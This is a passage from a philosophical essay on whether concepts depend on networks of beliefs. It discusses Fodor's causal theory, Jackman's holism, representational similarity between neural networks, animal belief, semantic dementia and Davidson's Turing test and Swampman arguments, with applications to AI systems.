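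Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity would be of little use even if we could measure it. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true. Imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond has no reason to buy an imitation. To explain what she does, we have to assume that her desire and beliefs are about exactly the same thing.

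Holists can explain the case of the diamonds. The desire and the beliefs belong to one person at one time, so the concept DIAMOND depends on the same network in all of them and has the same content. Similarity matters only when we compare different people, or one person at different times. The case of Nixon is harder for them. When Ben denies that any tree is over a hundred metres tall, he is wrong about trees. To say so, we need more than similarity between Ana's and Ben's concepts, which must pick out exactly the same things even though their beliefs differ.

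### Fodor's causal theory

Fodor's own theory gives this result without any network. He holds that a concept gets its content from a lawful causal link, so COW is about cows because a law connects cows with uses of the concept. The theory needs more than this link, because a horse on a dark night may also make someone think "cow". The frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees raises the same difficulty.

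Fodor therefore adds a second condition. The link between horses and COW depends on the link between cows and COW, but not the other way round. If cows did not prompt COW, horses that look like cows would not prompt it either. But if people had better night vision and never mistook a horse for a cow, cows would still prompt it. This one-way dependence makes COW about cows, so thinking "cow" at the sight of a horse is a mistake.

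On this theory, Ana and Ben share the concept TREE as long as each has a suitable link with trees, even if Ana recognises trees by their leaves and Ben by their bark. Their beliefs about leaves and bark may help maintain these links, but the concept would have the same content if different beliefs maintained them. An atomist can therefore agree with Davidson that anyone who has thoughts about guns will have many beliefs about them, but deny that these beliefs give those thoughts their content.

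Shea raises one of several objections to Fodor's theory when he asks why one link should depend on another. Suppose an engineer trains a network to detect mines, and one of its outputs also responds to certain rocks. The link with rocks depends on the link with mines, as Fodor requires, but only because the engineer wanted to detect mines. Her intention already has content, so it can't help explain where content comes from. Shea concludes that Fodor has described contentful states accurately without explaining what gives them their content.

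Jackman doubts that the theory can cover words such as "big", "quickly" and "unless". We can perhaps imagine a creature whose only concepts are RED, COLD and SWEET, but it is much harder to imagine one whose only concept is UNLESS. An atomist could give a separate account of such words, but would then have two theories where a holist has one. Jackman also thinks that atomism tends to lead its defenders to say that concepts are innate, or that the world comes already divided into the kinds our concepts pick out. Fodor was willing to say that concepts are innate, and Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, includes this "mad dog nativism" among Fodor's main proposals.

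Shea's objection matters most for AI, because developers train networks for their own purposes. It shows that Fodor's theory is incomplete, but not that a concept's content depends on other beliefs. Whatever explains the one-way dependence, such as evolution or a history of learning, could still apply to one concept at a time.

### Counting only some of the links

An obvious compromise is that a concept's content depends on only some of a person's beliefs. Perhaps nobody can have the concept TREE without believing that trees are plants, but believing that there is a tree outside the post office makes no difference. Ana and Ben could then disagree about the height of the tallest trees and still share the concept, as long as its content didn't depend on their beliefs about that height.

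It is hard to say which beliefs a concept requires. Philosophers used to rely on a distinction between analytic truths, such as "bachelors are unmarried", which are supposed to be true just because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, such as "some bachelors keep cats", which are true because of how things are. In 1951 Quine argued that no one had managed to explain this distinction, and that people could give up any statement if enough evidence went against it. For instance, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and a nineteenth-century chemist might well have said that atoms were indivisible by definition. When physicists later split atoms, people gave up that claim instead of concluding that the physicists had split something else.

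Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of Fodor's book *Concepts*, describe this as a familiar difficulty for anyone who defines concepts by their place in a web of beliefs. Fodor and Lepore think this is why the compromise fails. In their view, if nothing separates the beliefs that count from the rest, anyone who lets some beliefs count must let them all count.

The distinction between beliefs that matter to a concept and beliefs that don't can be real without being sharp. Someone who stopped believing that trees are plants would have to revise many other beliefs, while someone who changed their mind about which trees are tallest would revise almost nothing. The belief about plants plausibly matters more. But this makes importance a matter of degree, so the similarity between two people's concepts is also a matter of degree, and we still need a way to decide how much each belief counts.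 Davidson avoids this problem by refusing to list the beliefs a thinker needs, so his argument for holism gives no test of whether two people share a concept.

### How content can be atomistic and its basis holistic

Jackman thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing two questions. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A descriptive theory of a language states what its words mean, and a foundational theory explains why they mean it. A philosopher can be an atomist about what words mean and a holist about why they mean it, and Jackman reads Davidson this way.

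The result of an election depends on all the votes, but the winner is a person, and many different patterns of votes would elect the same person. Similarly, Jackman suggests, "cow" applies simply to cows, because this is part of the assignment of things to words that makes as many of the speaker's commitments true as possible. Here a commitment is anything the speaker accepts, including her inferences and the ways she has applied her words.

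We can try this on Ana and Ben by asking whether their word "tree" applies to trees or to shrubs. Suppose all nine beliefs they share are true of trees, and five are also true of shrubs.

| What "tree" might apply to | Ana's beliefs that come out true | Ben's beliefs that come out true |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 10 | 9 |
| Shrubs | 5 | 6 |

Ben's mistake makes his beliefs fit shrubs slightly better, since no shrub is over a hundred metres tall. But they still fit trees much better, so both speakers are talking about trees and Ben is wrong about their height. If he also came to deny that trees can shade a house and that builders make beams from them, his beliefs would fit shrubs better, by eight to seven. A word can therefore keep applying to the same things through many changes of belief and then switch to others all at once.

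This example holds the meaning of every other word fixed, but a real assignment could not do that. For instance, if the speaker believes that nothing is both brown and ochre, what "brown" applies to depends partly on what "ochre" applies to.

Jackman's distinction also answers what Fodor and Lepore regard as their best argument against holism. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that cows or brown things in general are, so the conceptual role of "brown cow" does not come only from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore conclude that a word's meaning is not its conceptual role. Jackman replies that conceptual role may still determine meaning. "Brown cow" applies to whatever is both brown and a cow, however complicated it is to explain how "brown" and "cow" came to apply to those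 things.

This seems the best answer to the instability objection. It lets people share a concept exactly while differing in many of their beliefs, and it does not require a list of the beliefs that count. Its drawback is that content explains less of what people do than Fodor and Lepore want it to. Jackman says that differences in how people classify things and draw inferences come from the network beneath a concept, not from its content. Content still explains whether people's beliefs are true and, often, whether their plans succeed.

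The proposal also doesn't show that holism is true, because Fodor's causal theory is a foundational theory too and also allows Ana and Ben to share a concept. Jackman prefers a holistic theory because it gives the same account of every sort of word, "unless" as well as "cow", and avoids the theoretical commitments that he thinks atomism brings. His theory also implies that nobody could have just one concept. On this account, a use of a word is mistaken when it conflicts with the assignment that makes the most of the speaker's commitments true. A creature with only one concept would have no other commitments to outweigh a use of it, so it could never make a mistake. If having a concept requires being able to misapply it, such a creature would not have one. An atomist need not accept this, since Fodor's one-way dependence is meant to explain error without any other concepts.

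### Comparing the spaces of different networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland brought this dispute to artificial neural networks. In a face-recognition network with three units in its middle layer, each face produces three levels of activity, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Faces that the network treats as alike produce points close together. Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in such a space, and that two concepts are similar in content if their positions are similar.

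Fodor and Lepore replied that this makes sense only within a single space. If Ana's network has three dimensions and Ben's has four, no position in one is the same as any position in the other. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person places rocks on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another places rocks at the same points on those scales, but also has a scale for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. It would be odd to say their concepts of a rock are similar just because they agree on the first three scales.

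They also asked what gives the dimensions their own content. Position in the space cannot explain why a dimension stands for redness, since the dimensions define the positions. Churchland appealed to causal links between the dimension and red things. They then asked why, if a causal link is enough for redness, it is not enough for dogs.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a practical way to compare spaces, which was to ignore the dimensions and compare the distances among points within each network. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) describes an early version, and they published a longer article in 2000. Suppose one network places crimson at a distance of 1 from scarlet, scarlet 4 from blue and crimson 5 from blue, and another network, with more units, gives distances of 2, 8 and 10 for the same pairs. The second network's distances are all double the first's, so both networks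 arrange the three colours in the same way even though they have no dimension in common.

To apply the method to two networks, A and B, an experimenter presents the same *m* items to both and calculates the distance between every pair of points in each, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances per network. The similarity of the networks is then

correlation of d_A(i, j) with d_B(i, j) over all pairs of items i and j.

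A value of 1 means that one set of distances predicts the other perfectly, and a value near 0 means that it barely predicts the other.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples form 196,251 pairs. Some networks received measurements of the light from each sample, in one form or another, while others received only the sample's number in a list. The researchers compared these different inputs to the senses of different species. In one experiment they also varied the number of units in the middle layer. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but among those with three to ten units and the same type of input, the average correlation between networks was 0.934. The correlations between the middle layer and the input were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks were not just copying their input.

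The results for different inputs were less clear. In another experiment, networks that received the measurements in three different forms had correlations above 0.8 with one another. But the three sets of inputs were already alike, and two of them had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. In the experiment that varied the number of units, the correlation between networks that received the measurements and networks that received list numbers was only about 0.3. The researchers thought this was most likely because these networks had less training. Shea reports that the 2000 article compared the rank order of the distances instead, and found high scores for networks with different numbers of units, provided that they had at least three.

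So we can compare the arrangement of points in different networks, which Fodor and Lepore had seemed to rule out. They replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a network's space of activity, each dimension is the activity of one unit, whereas in a space of meanings, each dimension would be a property such as hardness. A method for comparing patterns of activity does not show that patterns with the same arrangement have the same content.

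Shea thinks this reply assumes that each unit stands for one property. On his own account, content belongs to clusters of points, such as all the points that red samples produce, and networks of different sizes can have the same clusters. He takes a high score to be good evidence of shared content when two networks have learned to give the same answers about the same samples. But a low score is only weak evidence that their contents differ, because two networks could have clusters with the same contents and arrange them differently.

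His condition about the samples matters because distances alone do not show what the points are about. Hues form a ring, with purple between blue and red, and so do the months of the year. A network that had learned about months might arrange them much as another arranges colours, but no one would say that its point for July was about green. Laakso and Cottrell could match the points of two networks because they knew which colour sample had produced each one. They relied on causal links with the samples, as an atomist would. Churchland himself had come to say that content depends on both position and "causal relations to stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment".

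Researchers still compare networks in this way. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) sets out a related method for comparing brain activity with computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who use it can draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism, because two systems with similar structure may work differently.

### What each view would require of an AI system

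For an atomist, a state can be about something even if the system has no other beliefs. A network that only detected trees in photographs could have a state about trees. This state would not be a concept if concepts must be able to recombine in many thoughts, because the network would have nothing to combine it with. But the atomist can treat recombination as a separate requirement, about what a system can do with a content rather than where the content comes from. On this view, a language model would need a state with a lawful link to trees, not only to the word "tree". Trees affect what people write, so a causal chain runs from trees to the model's training data, but whether it is the right kind of chain depends on what a system can learn from text alone.

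If every belief helps determine a concept's content, and sharing a concept requires identical content, then no AI system shares any concept with a human being, since its beliefs, if it has any, will differ from ours somewhere. Ana and Ben share no concepts either, for the same reason, so this is not an argument against AI systems in particular. An AI system could still have concepts that it doesn't share with us.

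If similarity is enough, a model can share the concept TREE with people to a greater or lesser degree. A model with nine of Ana's ten beliefs would be very close to her if it lacked only the belief about the tallest trees, but perhaps much further away if it had no idea what trees look like. On the compromise view, only certain beliefs are required, and a model that rejected one of them would not have the concept. Nobody can say exactly which beliefs these are, so a single strange answer about trees would be weak evidence that a model lacked the concept.

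Jackman's proposal also implies a threshold, but one that depends on what else the concept in question could be about. A model's concept TREE is about trees only if assigning it that meaning makes more of the model's commitments true than any rival assignment does. For a language model, one rival is that TREE is about the word "tree" and the words that appear near it in text. To compare the two, an investigator would first need to know the model's commitments, which are hard to identify because a chatbot may accept a sentence in one conversation and reject it in the next.

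## Evidence from animals and from people losing their knowledge

Before there were language models, philosophers tested belief holism on animals, which may never have had the many beliefs that holists require, and on people who once had those beliefs and then lost them. People confidently say what dogs believe, even though a dog, unlike a chatbot, can't answer questions about what it is committed to.

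### The dog and the oak

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described the best-known animal case in the early 1970s. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog doesn't see it swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost certainly be right.

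Davidson replied in "Rational Animals" (1982). Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person who doesn't know how old the oak is could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. So replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true report of someone's belief into a false one. In the dog's case, Davidson sees nothing that would make "the oak" the right description and "the oldest tree in sight" the wrong one.

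We could try to avoid the problem by saying only that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat is up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson answers that the dog must still think of it in some way. The dog could hardly think of the oak as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. As with the gun, he says there is no fixed list of required beliefs. But if the dog has no such beliefs, he sees no reason to call its belief one about a tree, let alone an oak.

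The dog does behave as if it had some relevant beliefs, such as that cats can climb and that a cat that has climbed something is still nearby. It isn't obvious why beliefs about soil should count for more. Davidson could reply that the dog's practical beliefs fit many things besides trees. If the dog would bark the same way at a telegraph pole a cat had climbed, it may be thinking only of something that cats go up.

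Malcolm's supporters can also point out that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and often have no better method. Davidson accepts this but compares the dog to a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might reasonably explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would still be wrong. He admits that dogs behave much more like people than missiles do. Fellows holds a similar view in *Animal Belief*: if Fido rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic, the best explanation may be that he believed there was a bone on the lawn, but he did not literally believe it.

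Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson meant to deny only that anyone could confirm that dogs think, not that they do think. This fits Davidson's first two arguments, which he concedes do not prove that thought requires language. It fits the rest of Davidson's essay less well, because he says there that a creature without language cannot have a thought, and supports this by arguing that having beliefs requires the concept of belief.

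### Beliefs we cannot put into words

Stephen Stich, another American philosopher, thought both sides had a good case. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), he first argues that they do. If a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and goes there when he is thirsty, we explain this by what he believes and wants. The same kind of explanation works for a dog that goes to where it saw its food put. Dogs and people are so closely related that it would be remarkable if beliefs explained how people behave but not how dogs do.

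He then argues the opposite. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at the spot. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and no one could explain to him the difference between a real bone and a plastic one coated in flavoured soya. We would not say that a person this ignorant, and this unable to learn more, had beliefs about bones. The same goes for Fido's supposed beliefs about meat, yards and burying, so it seems we can't say what he believes at all.

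The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that dogs have concepts of their own, which pick out roughly the same things as ours. On his view, "Fido believes that his master is at the door" refers to a belief whose exact content we don't yet know, and which animal psychologists might take generations to discover. Stich rejects this because he thinks the difficulty comes from how we assign contents to beliefs, so no amount of research on dogs would remove it. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, distinguish his position from Davidson's, which requires a believer to have a large number of true beliefs. For Stich, we can state the content of a creature's beliefs only if it shares enough of our beliefs, so a dog might have beliefs that none of our sentences express.

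Stich's position is easier to accept than Davidson's, because Stich doesn't treat a problem of translation as a fact about dogs. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if thoughts must have definite content and sentences have it, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences can have thoughts. She also questions whether all human beliefs have definite content. Someone who hears a noise and thinks "there's something in the attic" may have no settled view on whether a draught would count as "something".

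In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) accepts that we can learn something from holism about how far thought depends on language, but denies that holism rules out simple thoughts in animals. The words we use to describe these thoughts have connections that go beyond the animal's behaviour. For instance, we connect "tree" with growth and timber, but nothing the dog does involves either. On this view, we can say that the dog thinks the cat is up there, as long as we don't read everything we know about cats and trees into the report.

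Starzak and Newen propose a way to tell which animals have such thoughts. Some ants carry dead ants out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. An observer can predict what an ant will do just from knowing that it has registered the smell, so she has no reason to attribute a belief about death to it. A belief, by contrast, can combine with many other beliefs and desires, and what the believer does depends on the combination. Of two people who believe that the sun is shining, one may go to the beach for a tan and the other may stay indoors for fear of skin cancer.

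They also describe a less obvious case, the nesting piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches on foot and lures it away. The bird can learn that a particular person is harmless, so its behaviour is partly flexible. But once it has classed something as a predator in this situation, it has only one response, so Starzak and Newen do not count its state as a belief. They think a state is more belief-like the less it is tied to any one response and the more widely it combines with other states. This view keeps part of holism, because a state that could not combine with others would not be a belief, but it does not require as many other beliefs as Davidson had in mind.

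### Pigeons and a parrot

According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, animal researchers who say that an animal has a concept often mean that it responds in the same way to all members of a category, or that it can learn an abstract relation such as same or different. Davidson and Evans would ask for more, but experiments on categories and relations help to show what animals can do without a human stock of beliefs.

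In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable showed pigeons 80 photographs per session, half of them containing trees, and rewarded the birds with food for pecking at the photographs with trees. The pigeons learned to peck mainly at these, and then sorted photographs they had never seen. They did not seem to rely on any single feature, since some of the trees were leafless or distant and some of the pictures without trees were full of greenery.

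An atomist could say that these birds had a state reliably linked to trees. But the experiment tested a single response, as with the plover, and gives no evidence that the birds connected trees with anything other than food. It also doesn't show whether the state was about trees or just about a range of shapes and textures common in photographs of trees.

Pepperberg's *Acquisition of the Same/Different Concept by an African Grey Parrot* (1987) describes a more demanding experiment, with a parrot called Alex. A trainer held up two objects, such as a red wooden triangle and a red wooden square, and asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?" Alex had learned to answer with his word for colour, shape or material. He was right on about 70 to 77 per cent of trials with new pairs of familiar objects, depending on how Pepperberg scored them, and on 82 to 85 per cent when the objects had unfamiliar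 colours, shapes or materials. Choosing at random among the three words would usually have produced a much lower score.

Two objects could be alike in one way and different in another, so Alex had to take account of both the question and the objects. He could not have succeeded by learning a separate answer for each object. His success is some evidence of the recombination that Evans required, though over a narrow range. Alex had a vocabulary, so he is not a clear case of a creature without language. But he had very few of the beliefs about colours and materials that an adult human has, so if he had a concept of colour at all, he had it with few related beliefs.

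### Mrs T

Stich later described Mrs T, a woman who could still say a sentence after losing the network of beliefs connected to it. He discusses her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on everyday psychology. Mrs T worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, first of recent events and later of what a president does and who George Washington was.

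Some weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not remember whether he was alive or dead. She did not know what an assassination was, whether assassinated people die, or what dying is. She could not say whether she had died herself. When asked again what had happened to McKinley, she replied that he was assassinated.

Stich admits that he idealises the case by supposing that Mrs T lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. He is arguing against the theory that a belief is an inner sentence whose potential effects determine which belief it is. On this theory, her illness erased nearly all her inner sentences but left "McKinley was assassinated". If she regained the sentence "Assassinated people are dead", she would at once conclude that McKinley was dead. The surviving sentence therefore has the same potential effects as before, and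 the theory implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she did not believe it.

This intuition counts against the theory he describes, but it is weaker evidence against atomism in general. Fodor allows that a person's beliefs may help to maintain the link between a concept and what it is about, and Mrs T had lost every belief that could have linked ASSASSINATION with assassinations. If she had been told of a shooting in the next street, she presumably would not have thought "assassination". Atomists and holists can therefore agree that she lacked the belief. An atomist can say that losing her other beliefs broke the link, while a holist would say that losing them took away the content directly.

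Stich's other examples suggest that whether someone has a given belief is a matter of degree. His eight-year-old son says that E = mc², but Stich is strongly inclined to say that the boy will express a different belief with those words after ten more years of science. Stich also imagines future scientists who say, as we do, that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but whose theory of hydrogen is utterly unlike ours. When he asked people whether these scientists share our belief, they tended to answer both yes and no. If the intuition about Mrs T is so firm because she had lost nearly everything, we cannot infer from it how much she could have kept and still lacked the belief.

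In another example, Stich describes two people whose networks of beliefs match. Tom, who lives in the twentieth century, knows a few things about a golf-playing politician called Ike, who is Eisenhower. Dick, in Victorian England, knows the same things about a different golf-playing politician called Ike. Most people Stich asked said that Tom and Dick had different beliefs, because the beliefs were about different men. So a network of beliefs does not determine what a belief is about, even if every belief needs one. Davidson would agree, since he thinks that our most basic beliefs are about their usual causes.

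Stich would not rest his case on these intuitions, which he says can change with how the question is put. Hewson ran experiments on people's judgements and found, against Stich, that the everyday concept of belief favours a "narrow" account, on which beliefs depend only on what is inside the believer. This conflicts with the verdict on Tom and Dick, who differ only in their surroundings. It does not directly affect the verdict on Mrs T, because the beliefs she had lost were inside her.

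### Semantic dementia

Mrs T's story is an anecdote that Stich tidied up for an argument, but some people do lose their knowledge of what things are while keeping many other abilities. In semantic dementia, disease damages the front of the brain's temporal lobes. At first, patients speak fluently and grammatically, find their way about and remember what they did yesterday, but they no longer know what many words mean or what many objects are. They also fail tests that don't use words. In one, the patient sees a picture of a pyramid and has to choose whether a picture of a palm tree or one of a pine tree goes with it.

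Elizabeth Warrington studied three such patients in *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory* (1975). They could often say whether something was an animal when they could no longer answer more specific questions about it. Hodges, Graham and Patterson followed this kind of loss over time in *Charting the Progression in Semantic Dementia* (1995). They asked a patient, J.L., to name the same drawings every six months. These are some of his answers:

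| Drawing | September 1991 | March 1992 | September 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Bird | Animal |
| Swan | Swan | Bird | Bird | Animal |
| Eagle | Duck | Bird | Bird | Horse |
| Ostrich | Swan | Bird | Cat | Animal |

J.L. first lost the ability to name less familiar birds. He called them by the names of more familiar ones, then called them all "bird", and finally no longer called them even that. Patients' drawings show the same drift towards the typical. In *A Duck with Four Legs* (2003), Bozeat and colleagues had patients look at a drawing and reproduce it from memory a few seconds later. The patients tended to leave out an animal's distinctive features, such as a camel's hump, and to add features that most animals have, such as four legs on a duck.

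In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Rogers and McClelland offer an explanation based on artificial neural networks. The same connections store what a network has learned about every animal, so it has no separate entry for ducks that is either present or missing. Similar animals produce similar patterns of activity, and slight damage shifts the pattern for a duck towards those for other birds. The network then makes mistakes about what is special to ducks but is still right about what birds have in common. With more damage, the pattern drifts among those for animals in general.

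These findings fit the idea that having a concept is a matter of degree. The concept SWAN did not clearly disappear at any point in J.L.'s decline. In March 1992, he could presumably still think about the swan in the drawing, but only as a bird.

An atomist can object that J.L. lost information about swans but may have kept the concept SWAN with almost nothing attached to it. The objection is reasonable early in the disease, when a patient may know that a swan and a goose are different birds but can't say how they differ. It becomes less convincing as the patient starts to treat swans, eagles and ostriches alike in naming, drawing and matching, because the supposed concept of a swan then makes no difference to anything the patient does.

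The losses also give the holist some support, because they are not random. If each concept had its own store, damage might remove SWAN and leave EAGLE untouched. Instead, similar concepts blur into one another. This shows that the brain stores knowledge of similar things together. An atomist can accept that, since Fodor's theory is about what gives a concept its content, not how the brain stores it.

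The order of loss also casts some doubt on Stich's example. Patients with semantic dementia usually lose details before general knowledge, whereas Mrs T had forgotten what death was and kept a detail about McKinley. Stich gives no diagnosis, and her illness may have been different. But she had told the story of the assassination for years, so the sentence may have survived as a familiar string of words, much as people can recite a prayer in a language they don't know. If so, she had kept an association between words rather than a belief, and her case does not show what happens to a belief when related beliefs are lost.

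### Testing machines as researchers test animals and patients

Psychologists have long had to find out what animals, infants and people with brain injuries understand, often when their subjects could not tell them. For example, they measure how long infants look at an event. Roskies notes that infants look longer at events they did not expect, so an experimenter can find out what they expected without asking. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk abstract from January 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, proposes using these methods on AI systems. It claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

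Each of the older cases differs from a language model in ways that affect what a test can show. The dog can see the oak, smell the cat and run after it, so there is little doubt that its states have something to do with the things around it, but we can't find the right words for those states. The words are easy to find for a text-only model, which will readily produce Davidson's whole list, from soil and water to leaves and burning, when asked about trees. The model would pass this test where the dog would fail, but Davidson's list was a list of beliefs, and the model's sentences are evidence of beliefs only if they express some.

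A chatbot would also answer every question that Mrs T could not, so it isn't in her position of being able to repeat a sentence but not answer questions about it. Mrs T had also had the concept for decades before she lost it. Her listeners knew what her words had once meant and could compare what she said with what she used to know. A text-only model has no such past, so its failures cannot be explained as the loss of a concept that it acquired in the ordinary way.

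Patients who have lost the ability to perform certain movements offer a closer comparison. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mahon and Caramazza found that such patients could still name a picture of a hammer and say what hammers are for. So a person can keep a concept without being able to act on it in the usual way. But these patients could use a hammer before their injury, so their cases don't show whether someone could acquire the concept without ever having seen or handled anything.

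A doctor can learn a good deal about a patient with semantic dementia from a short test, because someone who can't name a swan will probably also leave out its long neck when drawing one from memory. Researchers learned this by giving many patients many tests. If models fail in different patterns, a model's score on a test designed for people is much weaker evidence of what else it can do, and researchers will have to test models to learn which of their abilities go together.

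## Whether thought needs a history with objects and other speakers

Davidson held that thought requires a large network of related beliefs, but that such a network is not enough. He applied this requirement to computers as well as dogs. A timetable computer could tell a traveller that a flight left Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays, but he denied that it knew this, because it did not know what a flight was, where Turin was or even that Tuesday was a day of the week. An engineer could add these facts and many more, so the example did not show that a computer could never think. But Davidson also required a thinker to have interacted with the things it thinks about and with at least one other speaker, and adding information would not by itself meet these conditions.

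### What typed answers leave out

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The test conceals features Turing considered irrelevant to thinking, such as a human voice. Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, agrees that what a thinker is made of doesn't matter. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider his friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. But he thinks the test also conceals something that does matter.

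He first simplifies the test. An object might think and still be easy to tell apart from a person, so he has the interrogator question a single object and decide whether it thinks. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. From typed answers alone, the interrogator can tell that the object thinks only by telling what it thinks, and so what it means by its words.
2. Suppose the answers are in good English, fit the questions and show knowledge of the world. This can't be an accident, so somebody's thought must be responsible for them.
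3. That thought may not be the object's own. A programmer who understood English may have given the object nothing but connections between words. Its sentences would then have a meaning, but the object would mean nothing by them.
4. To find out whether the object means anything, the interrogator has to know how its words are connected with things and events in the world.
5. Typed answers do not show this, so they cannot settle whether the object thinks.

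We normally learn about these connections in one of two ways. If we know that a speaker is human, we can assume that she learned her language as people usually do, among the things its words describe. If we don't know her language, we can watch what she responds to, as in radical interpretation. Turing's interrogator can do neither. Davidson objects that the test shows the interrogator too little of the speaker's outward behaviour, whereas critics often object that it considers only outward behaviour.

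Davidson's revised test therefore lets the interrogator watch the object deal with things that both of them can perceive. The object's body now matters, because it must be able to respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to see that it does. Davidson thinks that large differences in perception, size or movement would limit communication and thought, but he does not require any particular sense organ, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people.

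A short session might still not be enough to tell whether a machine means anything by its words. Suppose a machine has a camera and prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson compares it with a man who has never seen or heard of dogs but has often met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are a different kind of animal. When the man first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because he learned the word from cogs and his word applies to cogs. His present responses are just like ours, so only his history explains why he means something different. The machine has no history with dogs or cogs, and Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything. An interrogator who knew nothing about its past would have to observe it long enough to see some of its history.

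The numbered argument is about what an interrogator can find out, and it is convincing if the interrogator knows nothing about how the object came to give its answers. It has less force for language models, because their developers know a good deal about how they were trained and could use that knowledge to investigate the connections between words and things. The example of the dogs is about what a machine can mean, and the claim that the right responses mean nothing without the right history needs a separate defence.

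### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and greet them in English. He moves into Davidson's house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. No one can tell the difference. But Davidson says Swampman can't recognise the friends because he has never met them, and can't mean house by "house" because he didn't learn the sound in a context that would give it that meaning. Davidson concludes that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

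Davidson denies that Swampman has thoughts because he lacks a causal history, not because his origin is strange. In a footnote, Davidson adds that an accidental or artificial object could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history, though he does not say how much. Davidson also held that a thought about squid must somehow trace back to actual squid. After a week in the house, Swampman would have a history with that house and those friends, but he might still have none with squid.

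This fits badly with radical interpretation. Swampman accepts the same sentences in the same circumstances as Davidson did, so an interpreter could make sense of him just as easily. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, makes the general point that when we check which concepts people have, what matters is what they can do, not how they came to be able to do it. An interpreter who knew a speaker's surroundings and everything he was disposed to do and say could already interpret him. Davidson could reply that an interpreter who learned about the lightning should withdraw her interpretation. But that would add history to the interpreter's evidence without showing that interpretation requires it.

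The cogs example is a better argument for the importance of history, because it shows that history can settle which of two things a word applies to. But this doesn't mean that someone with no history has no thoughts, and Kuczynski (2005) calls that inference fallacious in *Davidson on Turing*. He imagines Robo-John, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. Kuczynski accepts that Robo-John can't think about Plato or water, since he lacks the right causal connection with either. But Robo-John might still be able to think about other things.

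Kuczynski supports this with the case of a brain in a vat, which is cut off from the world but otherwise like yours or mine. It could dream, and he counts dreaming as thinking even when nothing in the dream exists. It could have the concept LEG, because a leg is whatever does a certain job for a creature, and one can know what that job is without having come across a leg. It would also be as good at mathematics as its twin in a body. Kuczynski says that if Turing's machine doesn't think, its lack of causal connections is not the reason, but he does not say that the machine thinks.

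Davidson can reply that, according to his holism, a thinker can't lose one concept without losing others. To know what legs do, a thinker needs concepts such as BODY, GROUND and WALKING. If none of these has any connection with the world either, it is hard to see what makes the concept about legs. Kuczynski anticipates an objection like this. He says that if all propositional thought required such connections, we should stop defining intelligence as the ability to handle propositions, since a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would plainly not be stupid. He may be right about intelligence, but the brain would still have no concepts that were about anything. Mathematics is harder for Davidson to explain. His examples of things a thinker must have had contact with are stars, squid and sawdust, and it is unclear what contact a thought about prime numbers would require.

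### Which cause a thought is about

Even a long history of looking at cows does not settle what the resulting thoughts are about. Each time a person sees a cow, earlier events have brought the cow there, and light from it reaches her eyes and sets off signals in her nerves. As Davidson points out in *Externalisms*, the usual cause of her thought could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the big bang.

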